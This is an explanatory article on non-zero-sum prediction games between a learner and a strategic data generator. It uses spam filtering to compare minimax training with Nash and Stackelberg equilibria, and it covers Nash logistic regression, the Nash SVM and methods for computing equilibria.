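# Non-zero-sum prediction games between learners and strategic data generators

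## The setting: a learner, a data generator and two cost functions

In game theory and machine learning, a prediction game models situations in which whoever supplies future data reacts to the predictive model that will sort those data. One player, the learner, chooses the parameters of the predictive model, which might be a spam filter. The other player, the data generator, controls, at a cost, how future data differ from the training data. Each player's cost depends on both choices. The game is zero-sum if one player's loss always equals the other's gain. Otherwise it is non-zero-sum, and the learner has to consider what the data generator wants.

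Most learning algorithms rest on the assumption that training data and future data come from the same probability distribution. Brückner (2012), in *Prediction Games*, lists several cases that violate it. Credit card criminals change how they withdraw money to avoid triggering a bank's alarms, attackers on a web service vary their requests, and viruses mutate and become resistant to the drugs that a predictive model recommended. A virus has no intentions, so the last case also shows that the theory only requires a cost function that predicts the data generator's behaviour.

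### Three parties to a spam filter

Spam filtering is the standard example. An email provider wants its filter to make few errors, and the two kinds of error harm the provider differently. Spam that gets through takes up processing time and storage. Blocking a legitimate message can lose the provider business.

Spammers want their messages delivered with little effort. They write message templates, which the hijacked computers of a botnet fill in and send, and they rewrite the templates when filters start blocking the messages. But a sales pitch that avoids every suspicious word sells less. Spammers don't benefit from harming the provider as such. If the filter wrongly blocks a customer's invoice, for example, the provider suffers and the spammers gain nothing.

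Legitimate senders also want their email delivered, and the provider fully agrees with them on this. Most never think about the filter, although people who send newsletters sometimes do.

### The two cost functions

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, put these interests into a formal model. The learner starts with a training sample $D$ of $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. Here $x_i$ is a message and $y_i$ its true label, $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail. A feature mapping $\phi$ turns each message into a list of numbers, for instance a one or a zero for each word in the vocabulary. The learner picks a list of weights $w$, and the filter gives every message the score

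$$f_w(x) = w^{T}\phi(x).$$

The filter uses a linear decision function, in which each word adds its weight to the message's score. The filter blocks messages with a positive score and delivers the rest.

The data generator replaces each message $x_i$ with a changed version $\dot x_i$ and leaves the label alone, since spam remains spam however the spammer words it. The changed sample is $\dot D$. It serves as a stand-in for future mail, which does not exist yet when the players choose. Both of them reckon their costs by working out what the old messages would look like after the change:

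$$\theta_{-1}(w,\dot D)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{-1,i}\,\ell_{-1}\big(f_w(\dot x_i),y_i\big)+\rho_{-1}\,\Omega_{-1}(w)$$

$$\theta_{+1}(w,\dot D)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{+1,i}\,\ell_{+1}\big(f_w(\dot x_i),y_i\big)+\rho_{+1}\,\Omega_{+1}(D,\dot D)$$

The subscript $-1$ marks the learner and $+1$ the data generator. (The labels happen to use the same two numbers, which is unfortunate but standard.) The other symbols are:

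- $\ell$, the loss function: what a player pays for the score of one message, given its true label.
- $c$, the cost factors: positive weights stating how much a player cares about each message. Each player's factors add up to one.
- $\Omega_{-1}(w)=\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2$, the learner's penalty on complex models. It discourages the learner from fitting $\dot D$ too closely, because $\dot D$ is only a guess at future mail.
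- $\Omega_{+1}(D,\dot D)=\tfrac1n\sum_i \tfrac12\lVert\phi(\dot x_i)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2$, the transformation cost: the average squared distance between old and changed messages.
- $\rho_{-1}$ and $\rho_{+1}$, the regularisation parameters, which scale the two penalties. A large $\rho_{+1}$ means that rewriting is expensive.

The model oddly merges every sender, honest or not, into a single data generator. Brückner defends this by arguing that senders do not compete with one another, since all of them want their mail delivered. The mathematics also supports the merger, because with the transformation cost above, the generator's total cost is a sum of separate terms, one per message. Once the filter is fixed, the best change to one message therefore does not depend on any other, and independent senders, each minimising the term for their own message, would make the same changes as the single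 generator.

### Opponents on spam, partners on legitimate mail

The learner's loss has to depend on the true label, because an error is a mismatch between the filter's decision and the truth. The generator's loss need not. A sender pays when the filter blocks a message, and it makes no difference to that sender's disappointment whether the message deserved it. The simplest version charges one unit for each bad outcome:

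| Message | Filter's decision | Learner's loss | Data generator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | blocks | 0 | 1 |
| Spam | delivers | 1 | 0 |
| Legitimate | blocks | 1 | 1 |
| Legitimate | delivers | 0 | 0 |

On spam the two losses always add up to one, so the players are opponents. On legitimate mail they are identical.

These all-or-nothing losses jump at zero and are flat everywhere else, which makes them awkward to minimise. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, therefore use smooth substitutes, including the logistic loss. For a message with score $z$, the learner's loss is $\log(1+e^{-yz})$ and the generator's is $\log(1+e^{z})$. For legitimate mail, where $y=-1$, these are the same function. For spam, one loss rises as the other falls, but their sum is no longer constant, so the smooth game is not strictly zero-sum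 even for spam. At a score of 0 each player's loss is 0.69, for a total of 1.39. At a score of 3 the learner's loss is 0.05 and the generator's is 3.05, for a total of 3.10.

### Best responses and equilibria

The two players' costs are antagonistic when one is the negative of the other, $\theta_{+1}(w,\dot D)=-\theta_{-1}(w,\dot D)$, for every pair of actions. The game is then zero-sum, and the learner has good reason to use minimax training, which minimizes its cost under the most harmful change to the data.

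Without that mirror image, the analysis starts from the best response: the action that minimises a player's own cost, given the other player's action. The generator's best responses to a filter $w$ form the set

$$B(w)=\arg\min_{\dot D}\ \theta_{+1}(w,\dot D).$$

With the logistic loss and equal cost factors, setting the derivative to zero gives the response explicitly:

$$\phi(\dot x_i)=\phi(x_i)-\frac{1}{\rho_{+1}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-f_w(\dot x_i)}}\;w.$$

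The generator pushes every message directly against the filter's weights, taking out words that count towards spam and putting in words that count against it. The size of the push depends on the fraction in the middle, which is close to one for messages that the filter would still firmly block and close to zero for those it delivers without hesitation. (The new score appears on both sides, so a computer has to solve the equation numerically.)

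Two solution concepts build on this. A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(w^*,\dot D^*)$ in which each action is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by deviating alone:

$$\theta_{-1}(w^*,\dot D^*)=\min_{w}\theta_{-1}(w,\dot D^*),\qquad \theta_{+1}(w^*,\dot D^*)=\min_{\dot D}\theta_{+1}(w^*,\dot D).$$

A Nash equilibrium suits games in which the learner and the data generator move at the same time. A game may have no equilibrium or several, and it takes a separate theorem to establish the conditions that guarantee exactly one.

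A Stackelberg equilibrium suits players who move in turn. The learner commits to a filter, the generator sees it and responds, and the learner chooses with that response in mind:

$$w^*\in\arg\min_{w}\ \max_{\dot D\in B(w)}\theta_{-1}(w,\dot D).$$

This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem with another player's optimisation problem as a constraint. The maximum matters only when several responses suit the generator equally well, in which case the learner plans for the one that harms the learner most. In the thesis, Brückner breaks ties in the learner's favour instead, but with the logistic loss and squared transformation cost the generator has a single best response in feature space, so the tie-breaking rule makes no difference. A Stackelberg leader knows that a different filter would lead to different data, whereas at a Nash equilibrium the learner takes the changed data as given.

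At both the Stackelberg and Nash equilibria, the generator changes spam much more than legitimate mail. Brückner and Scheffer computed how many words it changes at the Stackelberg equilibrium with logistic loss. At $\rho_{+1}=4$, it added 14.6 words to the average spam message and deleted 17.6, compared with 1.4 and 1.6 for legitimate messages. At $\rho_{+1}=64$, the spam figures fell to 7.1 and 8.7, and the figures for legitimate mail were zero to one decimal place. At the Nash equilibrium, Brückner and colleagues found 22.5 additions and 31.2 deletions per spam message in mail from a commercial provider, and at most one addition and one deletion per legitimate message. The 2011 paper attributes the difference to the shared interests of senders and recipients of legitimate mail. The formula for the best response also suggests that senders of legitimate mail have little left to gain, because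 the filter already delivers most of it. All these figures were calculated from the model rather than measured from the behavior of actual senders.

### How costs fail to mirror each other

Three separate things can stop a prediction game from being zero-sum, and they have different consequences.

**Private effort costs.** Even if the losses are exact opposites and both players weight every message alike, the players' costs don't sum to zero, because the generator also has a cost for rewriting messages that the learner doesn't gain from. When the players move simultaneously, the game still has the same Nash equilibria as a zero-sum game. The transformation cost depends only on the generator's action, so subtracting it from the learner's cost doesn't change which filter is best against given data. The learner's complexity penalty can be subtracted from the generator's cost in the same way.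 After both subtractions, the costs sum to zero. This method fails if the learner commits first, because the choice of filter then influences the generator's transformation cost, and the subtraction would make the learner count that cost as its own gain.

Brückner and colleagues point out that players with opposite losses can still have non-antagonistic costs, since each player weights the instances by its own cost factors. Suppose there are two spam messages, A and B. The learner loses one unit for each message that gets through, and the generator loses one unit for each message caught, before weighting. The learner puts weight 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, perhaps because A is large and expensive to store. The generator's weights are the reverse. If the filter goes from catching only B to catching only A, both players' costs fall from 0.9 to 0.1. The game is therefore not zero-sum, because in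 a zero-sum game no change can benefit both players.

**Different desired outcomes.** The generator may simply want something other than the learner's failure. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, bring many such goals into one notation. A user with features $x$ changes them to the $x'$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{1}\{h(x')=z\}-\tfrac12\,c(x,x'),$$

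where $h(x')$ is the classifier's answer, $z$ the answer that the user wants, and $c(x,x')$ here the cost of the change. The first term is one if the user gets that answer and zero otherwise. A loan applicant wants approval whatever the truth, so $z$ is always the favourable answer, and the merged sender of the spam example is in the same position. An adversary in the strict sense wants an error, so $z$ is the opposite of the true label. A user of a recommendation system wants a correct answer, and $z$ is the true label or the user's best guess at it.

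In that last case the generator cooperates with the learner throughout. Levanon and Rosenfeld call a task incentive-aligned if some classifier makes no more errors on the changed inputs than the best available classifier makes on unchanged ones. The owner of a spam filter has reason to keep its workings secret, but the owner of a system whose users want accurate answers should explain its model clearly, so that users can adapt in ways that help.

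The same idea applies to numerical predictions as well as yes-or-no answers. In *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026), the data provider wants the learner's prediction for each item to be close to a private target $z_i$, and is penalised for changing the features. This is essentially the 2011 model, with a target replacing the wish for delivery.

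### Where the idea came from

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) had already given the two sides separate utilities to maximise, where the later model gives them costs to minimise. In its spam experiments, the adversary gained 20 for each spam message that got through and nothing otherwise, and in the simplest scenario lost 1 for every word added. The classifier's side gained 1 for each correct decision, lost 1 for each spam message delivered, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message blocked. A zero-sum adversary would gain most from a blocked legitimate message, but this one is indifferent to it. The merged sender in the later model, by contrast, is worse off when legitimate mail goes missing.

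Dalvi and colleagues then computed a single round of responses. The learner trains a naive Bayes filter, a simple probabilistic classifier, on untouched mail. The adversary finds the lowest-cost disguise for each spam message that the filter catches, and uses it if the cost is below 20. The learner then recalculates the probability that each incoming message is disguised spam. One collection contained 481 spam messages, and the penalty for blocking legitimate mail was set at 10. The original filter missed 94 spam messages before the adversary moved, and all 481 once the adversary could add words. The adjusted filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

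Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that this result assumes the learner knows the adversary's costs exactly and the adversary believes it still faces the old filter. The outcome is therefore not an equilibrium, because an adversary who learned of the new filter would have reason to change its disguises again. When they ran the game for more rounds, with the adversary modelling each new filter as naive Bayes, it never settled in the word-adding scenario. Words used as camouflage stopped working once the filter retrained on them, but became useful again after the adversary dropped them.

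They left the general question of equilibria open because the number of possible strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features, and because they thought it highly unrealistic to expect optimal play from a spammer. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected to another assumption, that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and studied how an attacker could learn enough about it to evade it. Brückner and Scheffer (2009) returned to the equilibrium question in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, restricting the cost functions so that they could compute an equilibrium.

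## The case for training against the worst case

Between 2001 and 2007, before Brückner and Scheffer computed their first equilibria, several groups of researchers used minimax training to prepare classifiers for changed data, without asking what the data generator wants. With $U$ for the set of changed samples that the learner considers possible, the learner solves

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\dot D\in U}\ \theta_{-1}(w,\dot D).$$

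The set $U$ replaces the transformation cost. The data generator must choose its data from $U$, with no penalty for any choice. For a spam filter, $U$ might contain every version of the training mail in which each message has lost at most ten words.

### The guarantee

Let $\hat w$ be the model that solves this problem and $V$ the cost at the solution. Whatever sample $\dot D'$ the generator actually produces, as long as it lies in $U$,

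$$\theta_{-1}(\hat w,\dot D')\ \le\ \max_{\dot D\in U}\theta_{-1}(\hat w,\dot D)\ =\ V.$$

The bound holds because no member of a set exceeds the largest. The complexity penalty is never negative, so the prediction loss alone also stays at or below $V$. No other model has a smaller upper bound, because for every $w$ some change in $U$ makes the prediction loss plus the penalty at least $V$. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), who studied optimisation problems with uncertain data, likewise define an optimal solution as one with the best possible guaranteed value.

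The only premise is that $\dot D'$ lies in $U$. The generator's cost function appears nowhere, so a spammer may want sales or revenge. A generator that works out its best response badly does no more harm than $V$ either. Nor does the order of moves matter, since the inequality holds for each changed sample separately, whether the generator chose it before or after seeing the filter. (Like every cost in the model, $V$ refers to the changed training sample. The usual uncertainty about new messages remains.)

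Training against the worst case can make sense even when there is no opponent. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, by Dekel and Shamir, lets an adversary choose which input features fail, although they say that in many natural settings nobody makes that choice.

Minimax training is already common in ordinary practice. The support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, uses the hinge loss $\max(0,\,1-y f_w(x))$, which is zero once the score has the right sign and a size of at least one. When a straight boundary can separate the two classes, *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems* (El Ghaoui, 2002) describes the SVM as finding the boundary that allows the largest spheres around the data points while still separating the classes. For classes that overlap, *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008) proves a related equivalence,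 in which the adversary divides one budget of movement among all the training points. The penalty on the weights then equals the harm that this budget can do.

Choosing a penalty therefore means making an assumption about the adversary. According to *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017), the usual squared-length penalty matches an adversary whose changes have a limited straight-line length. If the limit instead applies to the sum of the absolute changes, the adversary can concentrate the whole change on one feature. The matching penalty then applies to the largest weight, which encourages the learner to spread its weights evenly.

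### When minimax, Nash and Stackelberg agree

In a zero-sum game, the generator's best response to any model is the most harmful change. The Stackelberg leader's problem is then the minimax problem, word for word. Whether a Nash equilibrium gives the same model depends on the gap in the inequality

$$\max_{\dot D\in U}\min_{w}\theta_{-1}(w,\dot D)\ \le\ \min_{w}\max_{\dot D\in U}\theta_{-1}(w,\dot D).$$

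On the left the learner moves second, and on the right it moves first. The gap closes if the game has a saddle point, a pair $(w^*,\dot D^*)$ with

$$\theta_{-1}(w^*,\dot D)\le\theta_{-1}(w^*,\dot D^*)\le\theta_{-1}(w,\dot D^*)\quad\text{for all } w \text{ and all } \dot D\in U.$$

In a zero-sum game this is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The model $w^*$ is also a minimax model, because its worst-case cost is $\theta_{-1}(w^*,\dot D^*)$ and every other model has at least that cost against $\dot D^*$ alone. So the same models are solutions under all three concepts, and the learner's cost doesn't depend on who moves first.

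Without a saddle point there is no Nash equilibrium, and the order of moves matters. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) contains a two-by-two example. With its free parameter set to a half, and one added to every entry to keep the numbers positive, the learner's costs are:

| | Disguise 1 | Disguise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 1 | 0.5 |
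| Filter B | 0 | 1 |

If the learner commits first, its loss is 1 with either filter, because the generator answers with the disguise that beats that filter. If the generator commits first, it does best with disguise 2, and the learner answers with filter A and has a loss of 0.5. No pair of filter and disguise is stable. From filter A and disguise 1, the learner switches to B, the generator switches to disguise 2, the learner returns to A, and the generator returns to disguise 1. The guarantee still holds, since the learner's loss is never more than 1, but a minimax filter is no longer sure to be the best answer to the data that arrive.

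The learner can do better by choosing its filter at random. As *Nash Equilibrium and Minimax Theorems via Variational Tools of Convex Analysis* (2024) recounts, von Neumann proved that every zero-sum game with a finite table of payoffs has a saddle point if the players may choose at random. Here the learner uses filter A with probability 2/3, and its expected loss is 2/3 against either disguise. This guarantee holds only if the generator can't see which filter the learner drew.

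A saddle point in which neither player randomises exists when both players choose from closed, bounded and convex sets and the loss is convex in the model's parameters and concave in the data. With neural networks, the loss is generally neither. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) proves that even a smooth zero-sum game can lack such a saddle point, local or global. This result also matters for zero-sum training of language models.

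### Four early models

The early minimax models differ mainly in which changes the adversary, an imagined generator who always picks the worst change, can make. The set $U$ of allowed changes is usually far too large to search, so each model needed its own way to compute the inner maximum.

**The minimax probability machine.** Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002), in *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, assume that the learner knows only the mean and covariance matrix of each class, which describe where its points are centred and how they spread. The adversary may pick any distribution that fits them. A known theorem supplies the inner maximum. If $d$ is the distance from a class mean to the boundary, in standard deviations of the score, then the highest possible probability that a new point falls on the wrong side is $1/(1+d^2)$. The best boundary puts both means at the same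 distance $\kappa$, as large as possible, and solves

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}=\min_{a}\ \sqrt{a^{T}\Sigma_{+}a}+\sqrt{a^{T}\Sigma_{-}a}\quad\text{subject to}\quad a^{T}(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})=1,$$

where $a$ holds the boundary's weights, $\mu_\pm$ are the means and $\Sigma_\pm$ the covariance matrices. This is a convex problem, about as demanding as training an SVM. Geometrically, an ellipsoid grows around each mean until the two touch, and the boundary is their common tangent.

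In one of El Ghaoui's examples, $\kappa$ is 2.87, so the error rate can't exceed 10.8%. The same boundary would have an error rate of about 0.2% if both classes were normally distributed. Lanckriet and colleagues show in *Minimax Probability Machine* that a learner who knew the classes were normal would still choose this boundary, so assuming the worst case raises the error bound without changing the decision. On five standard datasets with untampered test data, their linear classifier beat a linear SVM on three and lost on two. It scored 97.2% to the SVM's 92.6% on breast cancer data, and 85.4% to 87.8% on radar data from the ionosphere.

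**Interval data.** El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis (2003) let the adversary move each data point separately. Santosa (2005), in *Learning from Data with Uncertainty*, describes the model: each point lies somewhere in a box around its recorded position, and $\rho\sigma_{ij}$ is half the width of the box for point $i$ along feature $j$. The adversary pushes every feature to the more harmful end of its interval, which gives the worst-case hinge loss directly:

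$$\sum_{i}\max\big(0,\ 1-y_i(w^{T}x_i+b)+\rho\,\sigma_i^{T}|w|\big).$$

Here $b$ is a constant added to every score. The extra term charges the learner for putting weight on features with wide intervals.

**Feature deletion.** In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) let the adversary set $K$ features of each message to zero, choosing different features for different messages. With 185 words and $K=10$, there are about ten quadrillion ways to do this to one message. But the worst choice is easy to find, because it deletes the $K$ features that contribute most to the correct decision, those with the largest $y_i w_j x_{ij}$. They used linear-programming duality to rewrite the inner maximum over deletions as a minimum of equal value. Training then becomes one quadratic program, which they considered feasible for about a thousand messages and a thousand features.

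Their solution also shows how a saddle point can depend on the adversary's options. Suppose a spam message contains two telltale words, the spammer can delete one, and the learner wants the remaining text to score 1. A learner who sees the deletion before choosing weights puts a weight of 1 on the surviving word, for a complexity penalty of ½. A learner who commits first needs a weight of 1 on both words, for a penalty of 1. If the spammer could half-delete both words, the learner would need both weights even when moving second, so the penalty would be 1 in either order. The dual of the quadratic program contains such fractional deletions.

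A weaker adversary can be harder to plan for. If it has to delete the same $K$ words from every message, the maximum no longer splits into one small problem per message, and Globerson and Roweis found no efficient method for computing it.

Teo, Globerson and colleagues, in *Convex Learning with Invariances* (2007), allow any set of changes that preserve the label, such as small rotations of a handwritten digit or respellings of "Viagra". The set must be limited carefully, because one substitution and one insertion turn "Viagra" into "diagram". For each example, their loss is the largest sum of prediction cost and margin violation over all allowed changes and all possible predictions. Their models are linear, so each sum is linear in the model's weights and the maximum is convex. The loss is also never smaller than the true worst-case cost.

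The learner needs only a procedure that finds the worst change for the current model, not a formula for the inner maximum. It trains, finds that change for each example, adds it to a list of cases to guard against, and trains again. It repeats these steps until no new change raises the loss by more than a set tolerance.

Teo and colleagues tested this on spam, with 4,000 training emails from one inbox and 7,500 test emails from three others. A standard SVM classified 74.8% correctly. Training against the deletion of up to 14 words raised this to 81.7%, and training against an adversary who could halve the counts of up to ten words, or multiply them by up to eight, raised it to 83.7%. The test emails differed from the training emails because they came from other people's inboxes, not because spammers were responding to the filters. The gain is therefore good evidence that worst-case training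 helps with unplanned changes, but it provides little evidence about strategic ones.

### The price and the limits of the guarantee

Brückner and colleagues object that minimax training is overly pessimistic when the costs are not antagonistic. The learner gives up accuracy to guard against a worst-case opponent, whether or not one exists. For instance, such an opponent would rewrite invoices to look like spam, but the people who send invoices want them to look legitimate. Suppose that one filter misjudges 10% of messages under every change in $U$. Another misjudges 4% under the changes that senders really want to make, but 20% if somebody disguises invoices as spam. Minimax training picks the first filter, and the provider accepts 6 percentage points of extra errors to guard against an attack that nobody is planning. These numbers are invented, but experiments on spam have since measured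 the actual loss of accuracy.

In a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (2008), edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis concede that training against too strong an adversary can leave the classifier worse than a standard SVM. They therefore choose $K$ by testing on held-out data and allow it to be zero. When they deleted 50 random pixels from images of the digits 4 and 7, training against about 25 worst-case deletions gave the lowest error, presumably because random deletions do less harm than targeted ones. Tuning $K$ this way reduces the accuracy lost to worst-case training, but it bases the guarantee on changes that have already happened.

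A defender of minimax training can reply that the generator's goals are easy to misjudge. Even the models of Dalvi and colleagues and of Brückner and Scheffer differ on whether the generator loses anything when legitimate mail is blocked. A company that wants a competitor's newsletters blocked fits neither model. A learner that assumes no such sender exists has no bound on the damage, whereas a minimax filter covers this sender too, as long as the changes lie in $U$. Similar reasoning supports adversarial training of neural networks as a defence against every possible goal. The argument is most persuasive where a single failure would do great harm, and less so for a provider that can retrain its filter next week.

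The proviso about $U$ is serious. Spammers also add words and misspell them, as the *Dataset Shift* chapter acknowledges, and a filter trained only against deletions has no guarantee against either. In El Ghaoui's example, the 10.8% bound assumes that the learner knows the class means exactly. If the means may be off by 1.87 standard deviations, the bound rises to 50%.

If the learner makes $U$ larger, $V$ can only rise or stay the same. Globerson and Roweis tested their filter on one author's own mail, represented by 185 terms. It beat the SVM until they deleted more than about 20 terms per message, after which both filters did no better than always guessing the more common class. To set a sensible limit on $U$, the learner has to estimate how much rewriting a spammer will tolerate, which depends on what a delivered message is worth to the spammer.

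## The case for simultaneous moves: Nash prediction games

A minimax filter protects the provider against every change in $U$, including changes that no sender wants to make. Brückner and colleagues instead assume a rational data generator that minimises its own cost $\theta_{+1}$, regardless of the effect on the learner.

Nash prediction games assume that neither player sees the other's move. Email providers and credit card companies do not publish full descriptions of their security measures, so a spammer writes a template without knowing exactly which filter it will meet. The provider trains the filter without having seen the template. In game theory, such moves count as simultaneous even if they happen days apart.

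The best filter and the senders' best changes depend on each other. A Nash equilibrium resolves this circularity because each player's action is a best response to the other's.

### The four assumptions

Brückner and colleagues consider it rational to play a Nash equilibrium only if four statements hold:

1. Both players act simultaneously.
2. Both know both cost functions and both sets of possible actions.
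3. Both are rational, in the sense that they secure their own lowest possible cost.
4. The game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

The equilibrium needs to be unique because players who prepare for different equilibria can both do badly. Suppose that newsletter senders can put one of two tags on their mail, and that an email provider can set its filter to accept either tag but not both. In one equilibrium everyone uses the first tag, and in another everyone uses the second. If the senders choose the first and the provider chooses the second, the filter blocks the newsletters and both sides lose. Zero-sum games don't have this problem, because any equilibrium action of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium action of the other. Without the zero-sum assumption, uniqueness therefore has to be proved, which requires further conditions on the players' cost functions.

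Knowing the other side's cost function is a demanding assumption. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate the regularisation parameters by training on 400 of the oldest messages in a collection and looking for the values that worked best on 400 somewhat newer ones. This worked for the learner's $\rho_{-1}$, but the generator's $\rho_{+1}$ barely affected performance on the newer messages, although it did matter for the later test mail. They concluded that $\rho_{+1}$ is difficult to estimate without labelled future mail or outside knowledge about the senders, and used one fixed value per method in the remaining experiments.

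The Nash approach gives up the minimax guarantee and relies instead on the assumption that the generator is rational. A Nash filter is the best response to one particular set of changes, so if the generator miscalculates or has a different goal, no bound like $V$ limits the learner's loss. Dalvi and colleagues had already doubted that spammers play optimally. Brückner and colleagues admit they can't be certain of it either, and in one experiment they computed the equilibrium changes themselves and applied them to real messages.

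They say that whether to assume simultaneous moves depends on the application. They recommend a Stackelberg model if the generator can find out about the filter before acting. If the learner can keep retraining on what senders have done, they see the situation as the same simultaneous game played repeatedly.

### Why an equilibrium exists

The existence proof needs three conditions:

- Each player's loss is a convex function of the score, and its second derivative is continuous.
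- Each player's penalty is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. Its second derivative is continuous too.
- Each player's set of actions is non-empty, compact (closed and bounded) and convex, so that it contains every mixture of two allowed actions.

When the changed messages are held fixed, the score $w^T\phi(\dot x_i)$ is linear in $w$, so each loss is convex in $w$, and the penalty makes the learner's total cost strongly convex. A continuous, strongly convex function has exactly one minimum on a compact convex set, so the learner has exactly one best response, $b_{-1}(\dot D)$. By the same reasoning, the generator has exactly one best response, $b_{+1}(w)$. Because the costs are continuous and the minima are unique, each player's best response varies continuously with the other player's action.

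Now combine them into one map,

$$(w,\dot D)\ \mapsto\ \big(b_{-1}(\dot D),\ b_{+1}(w)\big).$$

It is continuous and sends a compact convex set into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that every such map leaves at least one point where it is. That point is a Nash equilibrium. (Brückner and colleagues cite a more general textbook theorem, but for these costs Brouwer's is enough.)

Convexity of the action sets helps ensure that the game has an equilibrium without randomisation. The earlier game with two filters and two disguises had no such equilibrium because the players couldn't choose anything between their two options. Real email has similar gaps, since a message either contains a word or doesn't. The model fills these gaps by allowing fractional values, so the generator can half-include a word. Brückner and colleagues expect this to make the filter more defensive than it should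 be, though still less defensive than a minimax filter.

### Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine

Two versions of the game share the cost functions and penalties given earlier and differ only in the loss $\ell$. For a message with score $z$ and label $y$, the learner's loss is $\ell(z,y)$ and the generator's is $\ell(z,-1)$, as if the filter should deliver every message.

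Nash logistic regression uses the logistic loss, so the generator's best response is the one already derived. If the equilibrium isn't at the edge of the action sets, the learner's weights satisfy

$$w=\frac{1}{\rho_{-1}}\sum_i \frac{c_{-1,i}\,y_i}{1+e^{\,y_i f_w(\dot x_i)}}\ \phi(\dot x_i).$$

The filter is a weighted sum of the changed messages, with spam counted positively and legitimate mail negatively. The weights never reach zero, so every training message has some influence on the filter.

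An ordinary SVM ignores messages that are safely on the right side of the boundary, because the hinge loss is exactly zero there. Brückner and colleagues wanted to keep this property, but the hinge loss has a kink at $yz=1$, where its slope jumps from $-1$ to $0$. The kink doesn't threaten existence, since the argument above uses only continuity and convexity. The proof of uniqueness, however, uses second derivatives, and the extragradient method needs slopes that change continuously. Their Nash support vector machine therefore uses a new trigonometric loss:

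$$\ell(z,y)=\begin{cases}-yz & \text{if } yz<-s\\[2pt] \dfrac{s-yz}{2}-\dfrac{s}{\pi}\cos\!\Big(\dfrac{\pi}{2s}\,yz\Big) & \text{if } |yz|\le s\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } yz>s\end{cases}$$

Far on the wrong side of the boundary, the loss grows linearly, like the hinge loss. On the right side it falls to zero and stays there. A cosine curve joins the two straight parts in a band of half-width $s$ around the boundary. Inside the band, the second derivative is $\frac{\pi}{4s}\cos(\frac{\pi}{2s}yz)$, which falls to zero at both edges and so matches the straight parts without a jump. With $s=1$, a message exactly on the boundary gives the learner a loss of 0.18.

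The number of words is a practical obstacle for both versions. One of the email collections in the experiments had 582,100 features. Brückner and colleagues used kernel principal component analysis to compress each message to $n$ numbers, where $n$ is the number of training messages, while preserving the similarities between all the training messages. With 400 messages, the generator's action is still a list of 160,000 numbers. A real spammer would also have to find a text that matches the chosen numbers, which is hard. The learner doesn't have to solve that problem, because it needs only the weights $w$.

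### Descent on the Nikaido-Isoda function

Neither player's cost function can serve as a target for finding the equilibrium, because lowering one may raise the other. The first solution method replaces them with a single function that is zero exactly at an equilibrium. The Nikaido-Isoda function adds up what the players would save by switching from $(w,\dot D)$ to $(w',\dot D')$, each on the assumption that the other stays put:

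$$\Psi=\big[\theta_{-1}(w,\dot D)-\theta_{-1}(w',\dot D)\big]+\big[\theta_{+1}(w,\dot D)-\theta_{+1}(w,\dot D')\big].$$

(This form assumes equal cost factors. Otherwise the generator's saving on message $i$ is weighted by $c_{-1,i}/c_{+1,i}$.) Let $G(w,\dot D)$ be the largest value of $\Psi$ over all switches. It is never negative, because the players can always choose not to switch. It is zero only if neither player can save anything, and then $(w,\dot D)$ is a Nash equilibrium.

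The algorithm starts from the original messages and an arbitrary filter, and repeats these steps:

1. Compute each player's best response to the other's current action.
2. Take the direction from the current pair of actions to the pair of best responses.
3. Try the full step in that direction. If $G$ doesn't fall by enough, try a fifth of the step, then a twenty-fifth, and so on.
4. Move, and stop once the actions have almost ceased to change.

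The third step is needed because jumping straight to the best responses can overshoot. The method comes from *Relaxation Methods for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems with Inexact Line Search* (von Heusinger and Kanzow, 2008), which gives an example with ten players sharing an internet switch. With full steps, each player's action alternated endlessly between 0.100 and 0.049. When the algorithm could shorten the steps, it took quarter steps and reached the equilibrium value of 0.090 in seven rounds. Von Heusinger and Kanzow also prove that the direction always leads downhill on $G$ if the costs meet a curvature condition. In prediction games, the conditions that make the equilibrium unique also guarantee that the direction leads downhill.

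### The extragradient method

Evaluating $G$ even once means solving an optimisation problem for each player. The second method avoids this by working with gradients only. Write $u=(w,\dot D)$ for a pair of actions, and let $g(u)$ contain the gradient of the learner's cost with respect to $w$, followed by the gradient of the generator's cost with respect to the changed messages. At an equilibrium $u^*$, no small permitted move lowers the mover's own cost, which gives the variational inequality

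$$g(u^*)^T(u-u^*)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every permitted } u.$$

Since each cost is convex in the player's own action, every solution of this inequality is also a Nash equilibrium.

When both players repeatedly take small steps down their own gradients, they can circle the equilibrium or spiral away from it even in very simple games, according to *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026). For example, the learner might choose a number $w$ to minimize $wx$ while the generator chooses $x$ to minimize $-wx$. The equilibrium is $(w,x)=(0,0)$. If the players start at $(1,0)$ and take steps of half the gradient, they first move to $(1,\,0.5)$, and after ten steps their distance from the equilibrium has grown from 1 to 3.05.

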